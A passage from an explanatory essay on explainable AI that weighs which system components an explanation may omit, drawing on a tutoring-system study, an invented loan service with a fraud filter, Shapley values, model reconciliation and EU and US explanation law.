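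These figures are hard to reconcile with the classification. The student matched five rules with a total weight of 432. If the four Reset rules are among them and weigh only 98 together, the remaining rule must weigh 334, and any advice based on it should have ranked far above Reset. The two calculations may use different scales, or the published example may combine pages from different sessions. A reader can check the arithmetic on every page but cannot follow the numbers from the classification to the hint, because the explanation omits the conversion between the two steps, as it did for the two credit reports in the loan example.

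### How the designers decided what to leave out

Before designing the explanation, the researchers asked students what they wanted to know. *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam and Conati, 2019) reports on a pilot with nine students from an introductory AI course. Every hint came with an "explain hint" button that opened a menu. Students could ask why the system gave the hint, ask how it chose the hint, describe another explanation they would like, or choose no explanation. The researchers had not told students that the button only collected requests.

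One student received no hints. The other eight responded to about half of theirs, asking why in just under half of the responses and how in just under a third. They received 8.5 hints each on average, so there were only about 35 responses, and the students asked why only about six more times than how. The researchers also asked the students to explain in their own words how and why the system gives hints, and judged that only five of the eight understood the difference. This is weak evidence for ranking "why" explanations above "how" explanations, although the students' ratings in the final questionnaire also favored "why".

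The students wanted explanations when they were curious and when they disagreed with a hint. One pointed out that a fast learner who gets a hint to slow down could read the reasoning and see that the hint did not apply. Another wanted to know why a hint had come at that moment and not earlier. Interest in explanations declined as the session went on.

Putnam and colleagues took their design criteria from the 2015 paper on explanatory debugging. The explanation should be sound, complete, not overwhelming and "iterative", with users choosing how much detail to see. After long discussions of the three components, they decided to sacrifice completeness wherever it would make the explanation too complex, and to favour "why" over "how". They described the result as a first version that would show them how much more users wanted. Conati's keynote slides, *Personalized XAI (Explainable AI)* (2024),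 list the criteria as iterative, truthful and not overwhelming. They omit completeness, though perhaps only because a slide had no room for the qualifications.

To find material for the explanation, the designers drew the whole mechanism as a graph. Rectangles stood for inputs and states, such as the student's current group, and ovals stood for the processes that lead from one state to the next. The states provided the content for "why" pages and the processes for "how" pages. The designers had hoped to give each element of the graph its own page, but that made the explanation too fragmented, so they combined elements into six pages under three tabs:

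| Page | Where students found it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Why am I delivered this hint? | First tab | The student's actions matched patterns that predict lower learning, and one action led to this hint |
| Why am I predicted to be lower learning? | Second tab | The two groups, their weighted rules, and how many of each the student matched |
| How was my score for each group computed? | Button on the second tab | The two divisions |
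| How was my hint chosen? | Button on the second tab | The ranked list of hints |
| How was my hint's rank calculated? | Button on the page about choosing the hint | The rules behind the hint and their weights |
| Why are the rules used for classification? | Third tab | The rules come from data on how earlier students used the applet and how well they learned |

Behaviour discovery appears only under the third tab. Students could read there that the system had grouped earlier students who behaved and learned in similar ways, and that the rules described the most prominent habits of each group. The interface did not explain how the clustering worked, how the program extracted the rules or how it set the weights. The designers considered adding "how" pages here but decided that the algorithms were too complicated. Instead, they put a button labelled "I would have liked to know more" on every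 page so that students could report what information was missing.

The published text of the pages also leaves out the human designer who turned the rules into advice. It describes the system in the first person, as the one that learned the rules and generated the list of hints, so a student who thinks a piece of advice is bad has no way of knowing that a person wrote it. The text omits the 40-action window too, which is part of the answer to the pilot student's question about timing.

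The pages also don't mention how often the prediction is wrong. Kardan and Conati report that the earlier version classified over 80% of new users correctly from the first quarter of their session. If the later version was similar, some of the students who felt that the system had misjudged them would have been right. Stating the error rate would have taken one sentence and helped the people who said in the pilot that they wanted explanations because they disagreed. Explaining the clustering algorithms would have taken much longer and helped them less.

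### What the students opened

The researchers recruited 72 students for the main study. They had to exclude those who never received a hint, and analysed 47. Of these, 30 could open explanations, while the 17 in the control group got the same hints without explanations. Each student read a textbook chapter about AC-3, took a test, solved three problems with the applet, took a similar test and filled in questionnaires. The researchers showed the explanation group how to open the explanations but let them choose whether to do so.

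Twenty-four of the 30 participants opened an explanation at least once, starting at the first or second hint. On average, they opened explanations for three quarters of their hints and looked at about three pages each time. An eye tracker showed that they looked at the explanation for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, with a range from less than a second to 140 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 38.5 seconds is enough to read around 150 words, but the pages under the first two tabs contain nearly 200, not counting the graphics.

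Those two pages received about two thirds of all page views, and the page about the origin of the rules received most of the rest. Few students looked at how the applet had calculated their score or chosen their hint, and nobody opened the page with the hint's rank calculation. This fits the pilot, where students asked "why" more often than "how", but the layout could have produced the same pattern. Each "why" page had its own tab and was one click away, while students had to go through two buttons to reach the page that nobody opened. Putnam and colleagues acknowledge this and plan designs that would separate the effect of the layout from students' preference for "why" explanations.

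Only one student pressed the "I would have liked to know more" button, asking for more detail about the rules. A single request seems encouraging, since the page on the rules was fairly popular, but the designers had cut that part of the explanation short, so the student may have wanted what they left out.

But the students' silence is hard to interpret. Some may have been content, while others may not have noticed the button or may not have wanted to spend longer on an experiment that already took over two hours. Pressing the button also did not bring up any further explanation, so students had little to gain from it. They also had to suspect a gap before they could report it, and students who have never heard of clustering are unlikely to notice that its workings are missing. In the music experiment, people could not tell whether a list of features was complete, even when it was. Open-ended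 questions meant to find out what explanations students wanted did not produce much feedback either.

The paper also reports why the six students who never opened an explanation didn't do so. Three found the hints clear enough without one. The other three hadn't wanted the hints, and one of them had not found the hint useful and assumed the explanation would be no better.

### Higher trust, but no detectable gain in learning

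The researchers compared the 24 students who had opened explanations with the 17 controls. On five-point scales, the explanation group rated the hints as more helpful, trusted the system more to give appropriate hints, and was more inclined to want such hints in future. All three differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The groups did not differ significantly on the other six questions, although the explanation group's ratings were generally more favourable.

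Those six include questions about whether students understood why they got the hints. So the explanations raised trust without detectably raising even the students' own sense of understanding. The trust may still be reasonable, because the hints do help people learn. But an explanation that only reassured students could have produced the same ratings.

Excluding the six students who never opened an explanation also makes the comparison less fair. Three of them did not want hints, and people like that would presumably rate hints as unhelpful and not want more. The control group had no explanations to open, so the researchers could not identify and remove similar students there. If such students were equally common among the controls, about three of the 17 would have been excluded had they been in the other group. In groups this small, that could account for part of the difference in ratings.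 Comparing all 30 students with the controls would have avoided the problem, but would also have diluted any real effect by including students who never opened an explanation.

On the AC-3 test, the explanation group achieved 49% of their possible improvement and the control group 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 41 students, the study could only have detected a fairly large effect. Students who scored low on conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes diligence and organisation, tended to learn more with explanations, while those who scored high tended to learn less. But this may be a chance finding, because the researchers tested a number of traits and only conscientiousness made a significant difference to learning. The result prompted a follow-up study, which Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) describe in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to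 users' characteristics*.

Strong readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, but weaker readers found them more confusing. The researchers suspect that the amount of text was the cause, and describe their explanations as quite complex and verbose. Adding pages on clustering and rule extraction would have made the confusion worse, unless the weaker readers didn't open them.

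The study compared a partial explanation with none, so it didn't directly test the decision to leave those pages out. The results suggest that a partial explanation can improve people's opinion of a system, but not that the missing part was unnecessary. To test whether it was necessary, the researchers would have needed to give another group the same six pages plus an account of the clustering and rule extraction. They would also have needed to test what students understood about the applet, since the test they used was about AC-3. Nobody knows whether students were left with a gap in their mental model or filled it with something false, such as the belief that a teacher had written the rules.

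The participants were also unusual users because they needed enough computer science, including basic graph theory, to follow the algorithm. Putnam and colleagues point out that such students may be more interested in the AI behind the hints than other people. They may also find a page about weighted rules easier to read. If only one of these students wanted to know more, people with less background might want even less explanation, or need a different kind.

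### Coverage kept, depth reduced

The designers insisted on soundness and gave up completeness. This conflicts less than it seems to with the opposite advice Kulesza and colleagues gave after the music experiment, because "completeness" combines coverage and depth.

The six pages mention all three components, so students who read them know that the system compares each student with earlier ones, predicts how well the student is learning and ranks the possible hints. The designers reduced depth, and only for behaviour discovery. The flowchart that seemed to help most in the music experiment mainly added coverage, so that result gives no strong reason to expect harm from leaving out the inner workings of one component. It gives more reason to worry about an explanation that never mentions behaviour discovery, because students would not know where the rules came from.

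The applet's explanation has no equivalent of that flowchart, however. The designers used a similar graph to plan the pages, but students saw only pieces of it, spread over three tabs. The first page connects the student's behaviour to the hint, and the third tab connects the rules to earlier students. Students had to put the whole chain together themselves, and on average they opened fewer than three of the six pages. A much simpler version of the graph, with one box per component, could have shown the chain on the first page without adding any detail about clustering.

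The designers also explained some parts in more depth than others, and the difference is hard to justify by what students needed. Hint selection got two pages, down to the weights of individual rules, perhaps because adding up weights is easy to explain, while behaviour discovery got one paragraph because clustering is hard to explain. But a student who disagrees with a hint has more use for details about the earlier students, such as how many there were and whether they resembled that student, than for the sum that put Reset ahead of the automatic option. The sentence "The rules come from 110 earlier students, and some people who learn well will still match them" would have given that student a reason to question the hint without explaining how k-means works.

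## Deciding which components to leave out

The applet's designers discussed at length what to leave out, and decided mostly by how hard each algorithm would be to explain. A writer can base more of that decision on facts about the system and its users by first drawing a graph of the components, then testing how each one affects the results, listing users' questions, and finally deciding component by component.

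In an invented online loan service, applicants upload a payslip. A document reader (a program that turns a picture of a document into text and numbers) extracts their monthly income. A risk model calculates a score from income, debts and payment history, and the service refuses anyone who scores below 600. A fraud filter checks the applicant's device, address and earlier applications, and can refuse an application whatever the score.

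Last month the service refused 1,000 people. In 700 cases the reader got the income right and the score was too low. In another 180 the reader got the income wrong, and the right figure would have lifted the score above 600. The fraud filter refused the remaining 120, all of whom had passing scores.

### Drawing the graph

The graph has a box for each component and an arrow for each piece of information that passes between components. The tutoring program's designers drew a similar graph to plan their pages. In the loan service, two paths lead to the decision. One runs from the payslip through the reader and the risk model, and the other runs from the device and address data through the filter.

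It helps to note beside each box who runs it, whether it can stop an application or only passes on a value, and whether it runs for every application or ran once beforehand. Decisions by people belong on the graph too. Someone at the loan service chose 600 as the pass mark, and a different number would have changed many results.

The components that are easiest to forget are the ones that discard cases before the main model runs. *Why Not?*, the paper on mission planning, describes a program that schedules satellite pictures. Before searching for the best schedule, the program removes any option that falls after a request's deadline or has too cloudy a forecast. An explanation based only on the search would leave out the cloud forecast.

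The graph also shows what the system needs to record. Winikoff proposes a separate log for each component, because a log of applied rules differs in form from a log of camera images. He also suggests tagging every action with the component that chose it, but notes that one tag is not enough when several components shared a decision. A question like "why didn't you do something else?" is harder still to answer, because the log must then show which alternatives the system considered. In the loan service, the crucial entry is the income figure that the reader passed on, because without it nobody could later tell the 180 misread cases from the 700 others.

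### Replacement tests

A replacement test swaps one component's output for a neutral or corrected value, runs the rest of the system as usual and checks whether the final result changes. On the 1,000 refusals, the tests would give these counts:

| Output replaced | Replacement | Refusals that become approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the reader | The figure that a member of staff reads on the payslip | 180 |
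| Risk score | A passing score | 880 |
| Fraud alert | No alert | 120 |

The counts add up to 1,180 because the 180 misread cases are counted twice. Correcting the income would change the results for those applicants, and so would raising the score directly. Each count is the number of results that depended on a component, so it would be wrong to present the counts as shares of the blame.

A misread income can be replaced with the correct value, but there is no equivalent correct value for a risk score. Substituting a passing score only shows that the pass mark was decisive. Explaining why the score was low requires comparing the applicant with other people, and the explanation depends on which people are chosen. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts whether someone will die within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age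 and gender dominated the explanation. When they compared him only with other older men, gender dropped out, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more. Similarly, comparing a refused applicant with all applicants would give a different explanation from comparing them only with those who barely passed.

The replacement value also has to reach every component that uses the original. Suppose the fraud filter also checked the payslip income against the income on the application form. A misread payslip could then trigger a fraud alert. If a test corrected the income for the risk model but not for the filter, the refusal would appear to come from the filter even though the payslip reader had caused it.

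Rereading payslips takes staff time, so most services would test only a sample. The estimate that 18% of refusals involve a decisive misreading has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 refusals, and about 7.5 points with 100. Small samples are even less reliable for rare causes. If a component causes one refusal in 200, a sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of containing no such case, so finding no effect in a small sample is a poor reason to leave out a component that can stop an application.

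Approvals need testing as well. A reader that sometimes misses a digit will sometimes add one, and people whose income it overstates may get loans they can't repay. They have no reason to complain at the time, and testing only refusals would miss them.

### Which omission matters to whom

The tests show what a component does, but not whether anyone needs to hear about it. To decide that, the writer needs a list of users' questions. Winikoff's question forms are a useful starting point: why, why not something else, what would happen if, what is this, how does it work, and how do I use it. He also suggests noting what the person wants the answer for, because a beginner puzzled by a small surprise needs less than an expert trying to establish fault. Leue and colleagues add that not everyone with an interest in a system wants an explanation of it.

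At the loan service, someone about to apply may ask what to upload. Someone who has just been rejected asks why, and what would change the result. An employee handling an appeal needs to know which component to check. Complaints and call records are good sources of such questions, and the graph shows which components each answer involves.

If no question leads to a component, the writer can consider leaving it out. But refused applicants, for example, won't ask whether the service misread their payslip if they don't know that a program read it. The writer therefore also has to ask what people would get wrong if the explanation never mentioned the component.

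| Component left out | People it affects most | What they might do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The 180 whose income it misread | Pay off debts or look for a better-paid job, when a clearer scan would have been enough |
| Risk model | The 880 with low scores | Guess at the reason |
| Fraud filter | The 120 it refused | Try to improve a score that had already passed |

Leaving the document reader out of the explanation is especially harmful because the service can't identify the 180 applicants whose documents were misread. It would have corrected any misreadings it had found. The applicants can spot the mistake at once, but only if the service shows them which figure it used. It therefore has to show the figure to all 880 people with low scores. For 700 of them, this means reading one line with a number they already know.

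The log records each alert from the fraud filter, so the service knows exactly whom it refused because of one. It can mention the filter briefly to everyone and give any further detail only to those 120 people.

The effect of leaving out the filter also depends on who the explanation is for. On a page for all customers, "We refuse applications that score below 600" is true but incomplete. In a letter to one of the 120 people the filter refused, giving a low score as the reason would be false. The filter causes the fewest refusals of any component, but an explanation without it can mislead everyone it refuses, so a writer shouldn't choose components only by how many refusals they cause.

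### When components act together

Replacing one component at a time works as long as each refusal has a single cause. Suppose 40 more applicants had both a failing score and a fraud alert. If the tester gives them a passing score, the filter still refuses them, and if the tester removes the alert instead, their score is still too low. A writer who kept only the components whose replacement changed the result would have no reason to give these 40 people for their refusal.

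Replacing both outputs together reveals the cause. Testing every combination is easy with three components, which have eight combinations, but ten components have 1,024.

One way to summarise all these combinations is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Imagine replacing the components' outputs one after another, and crediting each component with whatever change occurs at its turn. The Shapley value is a component's average credit over all possible orders:

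φᵢ = (1/m!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here m is the number of components, and the sum runs over all m! orders of replacing them. S is the set of components replaced before component i, and v(S) is the result after replacing only those, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. For the 40 applicants, the approval always comes with the second replacement. The score is second in half of the orders and the alert is second in the other half, so each gets a value of ½. The values always add up to the total change, a property called efficiency.

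However, equal Shapley values can hide what applicants most need to know, which is whether they have to fix one thing or two. Suppose the reader misread an applicant's income, the payment history wrongly includes a missed payment, and correcting either mistake would lift the score above 600. Whichever correction comes first gets all the credit, so the values are again ½ and ½, even though this applicant has to fix only one thing and the 40 have to fix two. A letter must say "either" or "both", and whoever writes it can tell which is right from the results for the separate combinations, but not from the Shapley values.

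Chen and colleagues use Shapley values to pass credit back through a chain of models, converting it at each hand-off, as in the earlier example of late payments. The bank divides the credit for its decision between its own data and the scores it bought. It sends each score's share to the company that produced the score, which divides the share among its own inputs and sends the result back. No company has to reveal its model, but all of them must cooperate and use the same people for comparison.

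To try this out, the researchers split real data on home-equity loans into three parts and trained a fraud model, a credit model and a bank model that used the scores from the other two. Explaining only the bank model showed that the fraud and credit scores were extremely important, which would not help an applicant much. Tracing the decision back through those two models showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last late payment. As a check, the researchers hid the five of the 22 inputs that seemed to matter most and measured how much the predictions changed. The method did about as well as the best methods that need access to all three models, and ran several orders of magnitude faster.

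A writer would still have to interpret the output carefully. According to the paper, a low number of months since the last late payment counted in an applicant's favour. Read literally, this means a recent late payment helps. Perhaps the data recorded "never late" as a negative number, but only someone who knows the data could tell. The method can also miss effects that cancel out. If an applicant's low income and long employment leave the credit score equal to the comparison person's, the method attributes no effect to either, though averaging over many comparison people reduces this problem.

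Chen and colleagues also stress that their values are approximate. They suggest that exact methods or simpler models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, but concede that neither is feasible when different companies own the models. Credit decisions are often high-stakes and split between companies, so lenders may have to choose between an approximate explanation of the whole chain and an exact explanation of one part.

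### Grounds for keeping a component

A component normally belongs in the explanation of a result if it changed that result. Naming one that didn't can waste money. In the test described in *Why Not?*, a simple explanation program listed a missing link to the ground among the reasons for two of seven rejected satellite requests. Full storage on the satellites was enough to block both requests, so an operator who paid for an extra ground contact would still have had them rejected.

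On its own, this criterion would include too many components. A program that converts uploaded photos to a standard format would also change results if it failed, but hardly anyone needs to hear about it unless it fails often. The criterion would also exclude components that belong in the explanation, because the service can't determine whether a misreading changed the result in an individual case. The explanation has to include the document reader because its misreadings affect some applicants, even though they didn't affect most of the people who will read about it.

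Another reason to keep a component is that the user can act on it or contest it. Acting and contesting can require different content. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing people with others of the same age and gender, so that these features, which people usually can't change, lose importance in the explanation. That makes sense for someone who wants to live longer. But a loan applicant who suspects age discrimination needs to know how much age affected the decision, which this comparison would hide.

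The usual objection to telling people what they can act on is that some of this information lets them game the system, improving the measurement but not what it is supposed to measure. If the risk model uses the bank balance from one day of the month, applicants who know this can borrow money from a friend for that day. Other information makes the score more accurate, because applicants who learn that blurred scans cause mistakes, for example, will upload clearer ones. The service can publish advice of that kind freely and be more cautious about disclosing anything that would raise a score without making the applicant more likely to repay.

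A component may also be worth mentioning because it uses data people wouldn't expect. Applicants presumably expect a lender to look at their income, but perhaps not at the phone they applied with, and they can't object to a use of data they have never heard of. Before explaining anything, the writer can ask a few people to list the data they think the service uses.

Full lists of data quickly become unmanageable. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 US Federal Trade Commission study in which a single data broker held 3,000 types of data on nearly every American consumer. Naming the source and general category is more practical. The details can also expose other people. If the filter flagged an address because of an earlier application from it, a precise explanation might reveal that a flatmate had applied for a loan. A surprising piece of data can also distract from whatever decided the case,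 so the explanation should indicate how much that piece counted.

Finally, a component that can overrule the others should stay in the explanation, because what the explanation says about the others is true only when they aren't overruled. The fraud filter is the obvious example, but it is also the component that companies have the best reasons to keep secret. If the service revealed that three applications from one phone in a week trigger an alert, fraudsters would submit only two.

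However, that argument applies to depth and hardly at all to coverage. Fraudsters will already assume that a lender checks for fraud, so the sentence "A separate fraud check can refuse an application by itself" doesn't help them. It does help the honest people among the 120. If there are 30 of them, they need to know that the fraud filter refused them and how to get a person to review their case, but they don't need to know the filter's rules.

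Some information will still leak. If people the filter refuses get a different letter, a forger who gets the ordinary letter about a low score learns that the forgery went undetected. The service could prevent this only by giving the 120 a false reason or giving nobody a reason.

An applicant with a low score might be told, "We read your monthly income as €2,400. Your score was 540, and you needed 600. Your income counted most against you. A separate fraud check can also refuse applications, but it did not refuse yours." This explanation mentions all three components but leaves out how the document reader recognises digits, how the risk model weighs its inputs and what triggers the fraud filter.

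### Finding the least that must be said

Some researchers have defined the shortest adequate explanation precisely enough for a computer to search for it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes model reconciliation, a method for robots and other systems that plan a series of actions. The method assumes that a plan puzzles people when their mental model differs from the system's model. An explanation is a set of true corrections to their mental model, after which the plan makes sense.

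Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. People who don't know this expect it to pick up a block and drive off, and think tucking the arm is a waste of time.

Sreedharan and colleagues want explanations to meet several conditions, including these:

- *Completeness*: in the corrected mental model, no other plan is better than the robot's. In symbols, C(π, M) = C*(M), where M is the corrected mental model, C(π, M) is the cost of the robot's plan π according to that model, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan.
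- *Conciseness*: the explanation contains as few corrections as possible.
- *Monotonicity*: the explanation stays complete whatever else the person goes on to learn about the robot's model.

This kind of completeness requires far less than telling the whole truth. An explanation can leave out most of the system, either because the person already understands those parts correctly or because they don't affect whether the plan looks best.

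The shortest complete explanation for the Fetch makes one correction, that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked. But this explanation isn't monotonic. If the person later learns that the robot must also lower its torso before moving, but not that tucking the arm lowers the torso, they will think the plan lacks a step. The shortest monotonic explanation therefore makes two corrections, that tucking the arm also lowers the torso and that the robot can't move until its torso is down. It leaves out the earlier correction about the arm, so adding to the shortest complete explanation doesn't always produce the shortest monotonic one.

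The same thing can happen with the loan service. An applicant learns that the fraud filter refused them because their address didn't match its records, so the refusal makes sense. Then they read that the filter ignores mismatches for people who have been customers for over a year. They have been a customer for three years, so the refusal is puzzling again. They don't know that the filter restarts the count when a customer moves house. If customers are likely to come across the one-year rule, the letter should include this fact from the start.

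Model reconciliation also shows why it isn't enough to explain only the components that took part in a result. Sreedharan and colleagues consider an explanation that corrects only people's beliefs about the actions in the robot's plan. It can include unnecessary information and still be incomplete, because the confusion may come from a false belief about an action the robot *didn't* take. For example, a loan applicant may believe that a relative's guarantee makes up for a low score. No component of the loan service deals with guarantees, but the refusal won't make sense to the applicant until somebody corrects that belief.

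The method requires the system to know what the person believes, and the basic version assumes that people reason perfectly from those beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't, but report studies in which the explanations were useful anyway. If people say which result they expected, the explanation can be shorter, because it only has to address that alternative.

A more serious problem for loans is that the method assumes the system's model is correct and looks for the fewest facts that will make people agree with it. For one of the 180 applicants whose income was misread, "Your score was below 600" might be enough to make the refusal look right, and the applicant would never find out about the mistake. People who may need to contest a result also need the facts that could show it is wrong.

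*Why Not?* searches the system's own rules, which requires no information about what users believe. When an operator asks why the scheduler rejected a request, the program first adds a requirement that the request be in the schedule. If that makes it impossible to satisfy all the rules at once, the program removes one rule and checks again. If the remaining rules still conflict, the removed rule wasn't needed to explain the rejection and stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. After trying every rule, the program is left with a minimal conflict set, meaning rules that together block the request and would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed.

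The paper tests this on a single case with three satellites, ten requests and one ground station in Svalbard. Two of the satellites never came within range of the station, so they couldn't send pictures down, and the third didn't have enough free storage for a new picture. Seven requests were impossible to schedule, and their conflict sets contained about two rules on average. For three of the seven, the causes included both the missing ground link and the lack of storage. A simpler program, which examined each satellite pass separately and reported on the most promising one, missed the storage problem all three times.

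The paper warns that such partial diagnoses can lead to corrections that have no effect. In these three cases, though, solving either problem would have been enough, because each request needed only one working satellite. With a partial diagnosis, the operator would have lost the chance to choose the cheaper solution.

*Why Not?* also proposes a search for the smallest change that would get a request accepted, limited to things the operator controls, such as accepting a cloudier picture or adding a ground contact. The program then runs the scheduler again to confirm that the change works. This search is a formal version of keeping what the user can act on. Corrections based on the conflict sets worked for all seven requests in the test, but the search itself was not tested, and no operators took part.

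A minimal conflict set can mislead when an application has more than one. For the 40 applicants with both a low score and a fraud alert, either problem is enough for a refusal, so each is a minimal conflict set by itself. The removal procedure finds only one, and which one depends on the order in which it tries the rules. If the letter mentions only the score, an applicant could spend a year improving it and still be refused by the fraud filter. To avoid this, the service can assume the applicant has fixed the first problem, run the search again and repeat until the application passes.

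The procedure is also less helpful with learned models, which don't consist of separate rules to remove. It can treat "the score must be at least 600" as a rule, but it can't explain why the model gave a score of 540.

### What the law requires

The European Union's leading case on explaining automated decisions involved a phone contract for €10 a month. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, a mobile phone operator in Austria turned down a customer because of an automated credit check by another company, Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, adds that the customer's credit score was good, so the refusal must have been hard to understand.

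The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions about them. In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used, and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

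The Court did not specify which components an explanation must cover, but its wording suggests that the loan service's explanations should cover the filter and the income figure that the reader extracted. The filter refused 120 people, and a letter about the risk score would not describe the procedure "actually applied" to them. The income figure is personal data that the service used, whether or not it is correct.

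Companies can't leave something out of an explanation just because it is a trade secret. If they believe an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's protected data, they must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule when it would reveal a trade secret.

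Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the phrase appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding, but Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the binding rights together require an explanation in practice. Companies still have a good deal of latitude in what they explain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) lists what an explanation of a credit score could include, from the bare fact that an AI system was involved to a set of mathematical formulae. The judgment seems to rule out both extremes as sufficient on their own, but leaves open which explanations in between would be enough.

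Under the EU's AI Act, people can also ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 86*, current text). This applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The explanation therefore has to cover more than the model, including how it fits among the other steps. In its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer federation BEUC insists that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

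It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amendment in July 2026 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the requirements for the high-risk systems in question to 2 December 2027. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only parts of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally, the right already applies. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed parts, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Systems already in use by then will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

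It is also uncertain how far Article 86 covers loans. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. However, the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the loan service's filter might not count as high-risk. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring at all. The article also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. For now, a lender is safer following the GDPR judgment.

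Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024, requires online platforms, except small ones, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. This is a general description for all users, and requiring only the "main" parameters allows platforms to omit others.

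In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the required score is not enough, so the sample letter above would not comply without its sentence about income. Under the official commentary on the regulation, if a lender uses both a scoring system and human judgement, the reasons must come from the component that the applicant failed. By the same logic, the 120 applicants with passing scores should get a reason from the fraud filter.

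## Simplifying without saying something false

A writer who has decided which components to mention usually still has too much to say about them. Shortening the account can make it false, and some ways of shortening it are much more likely to do so than others.

### Four ways to shorten an explanation

A writer can simplify by dropping a part, grouping several parts under one true description, explaining a surrogate model in place of the real one, or using an analogy. The table shows how each method affects soundness, with a good and a bad sentence that the loan service might write.

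| Method | Effect on soundness | Good sentence | Bad sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a part | None, unless the wording denies that the part exists | "Your low income reduced your score." | "Your income determines your score." |
| Grouping parts | None, if the description is true of the whole group | "We run two automated checks, one on your finances and one for fraud, and you need to pass both." | "Our AI judges how likely you are to repay, and that decides the result." |
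| Explaining a surrogate | Reduces it, unless the sentence only reports a pattern | "Most applicants who spend over 40% of their income on debts score below 600." | "We refuse applicants who spend over 40% of their income on debts." |
| Using an analogy | Depends on which similarities the reader infers | "Like a smoke alarm, our fraud check sometimes goes off when nothing is wrong." | "Our system considers your application like an experienced bank manager." |

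Dropping a part is the safest method, but it becomes riskier when the writer ranks what remains. A ranking like "Your income counted most against you" depends on the comparison, as with the 74-year-old man's risk of death, and it can change even when the applicant is compared with two people who have the same score. Suppose the score is monthly income minus monthly debt payments, the applicant earns €2,400 and pays €600, and two other people both score 2,300. Compared with the first, who earns €3,000 and pays €700, the applicant loses 600 points on income and gains 100 on debts, so income counted most. Compared with the second, who earns €2,400 and pays €100, the applicant loses nothing on income and 500 points on debts.

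*Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia, Saowakon and colleagues, 2023) proves that no formula for dividing up the credit can avoid this problem and also meet three modest conditions, such as giving no credit to data the model ignores. A writer can still make the sentence true by naming the comparison: "Compared with the average applicant we approved, your income counted most against you."

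The good example groups the document reader and the risk model as a check on the applicant's finances. The bad example applies "how likely you are to repay" to the whole service, including the fraud filter, so it misinforms the 120 people the filter refused. Even the good example hides the document reader, so a letter that uses it still needs a line with the income figure.

The two surrogate sentences contain the same rule. The first reports it as a pattern, which the service can verify by counting. The second presents it as the mechanism, although the service has no such rule. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends this kind of rewording, and would call such statements "trends" or "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

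A writer who uses an analogy cannot control which similarities people infer. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which deliberately straightens the tunnels. It works well for planning a train journey, but people who use it to judge walking distances will misjudge them. Comparing the risk model to a bank manager, as the table does, suggests that it would take an illness into account, but it uses only income, debts and payment history. Comparing the fraud filter to a smoke alarm is better, but a smoke alarm only warns people, while the filter can refuse an application by itself. The letter should state that difference too.

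### Showing the values that pass between components

Jia and colleagues also describe a way to shorten an explanation without approximating anything. It works when one component passes readable values to the next. They illustrate it with a hypothetical system that predicts a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer:

1. Model A takes in the patient's raw health records.
2. It outputs whether each of a few meaningful concepts is present, such as abdominal pain, a personal history of cancer and abnormal lab results.
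3. Model B calculates the risk score from A's output and nothing else.
4. The explanation shows A's output and leaves out how A produced it.

Someone with access to the system can verify that B receives no other information, so the patient sees everything that B used.

More generally, the method cuts the graph of a system in two, with all the inputs on one side and the final result on the other. The explanation lists the value of every step on the input side that feeds directly into the other side. Since every path from the inputs to the result crosses the cut, these values determine the result.

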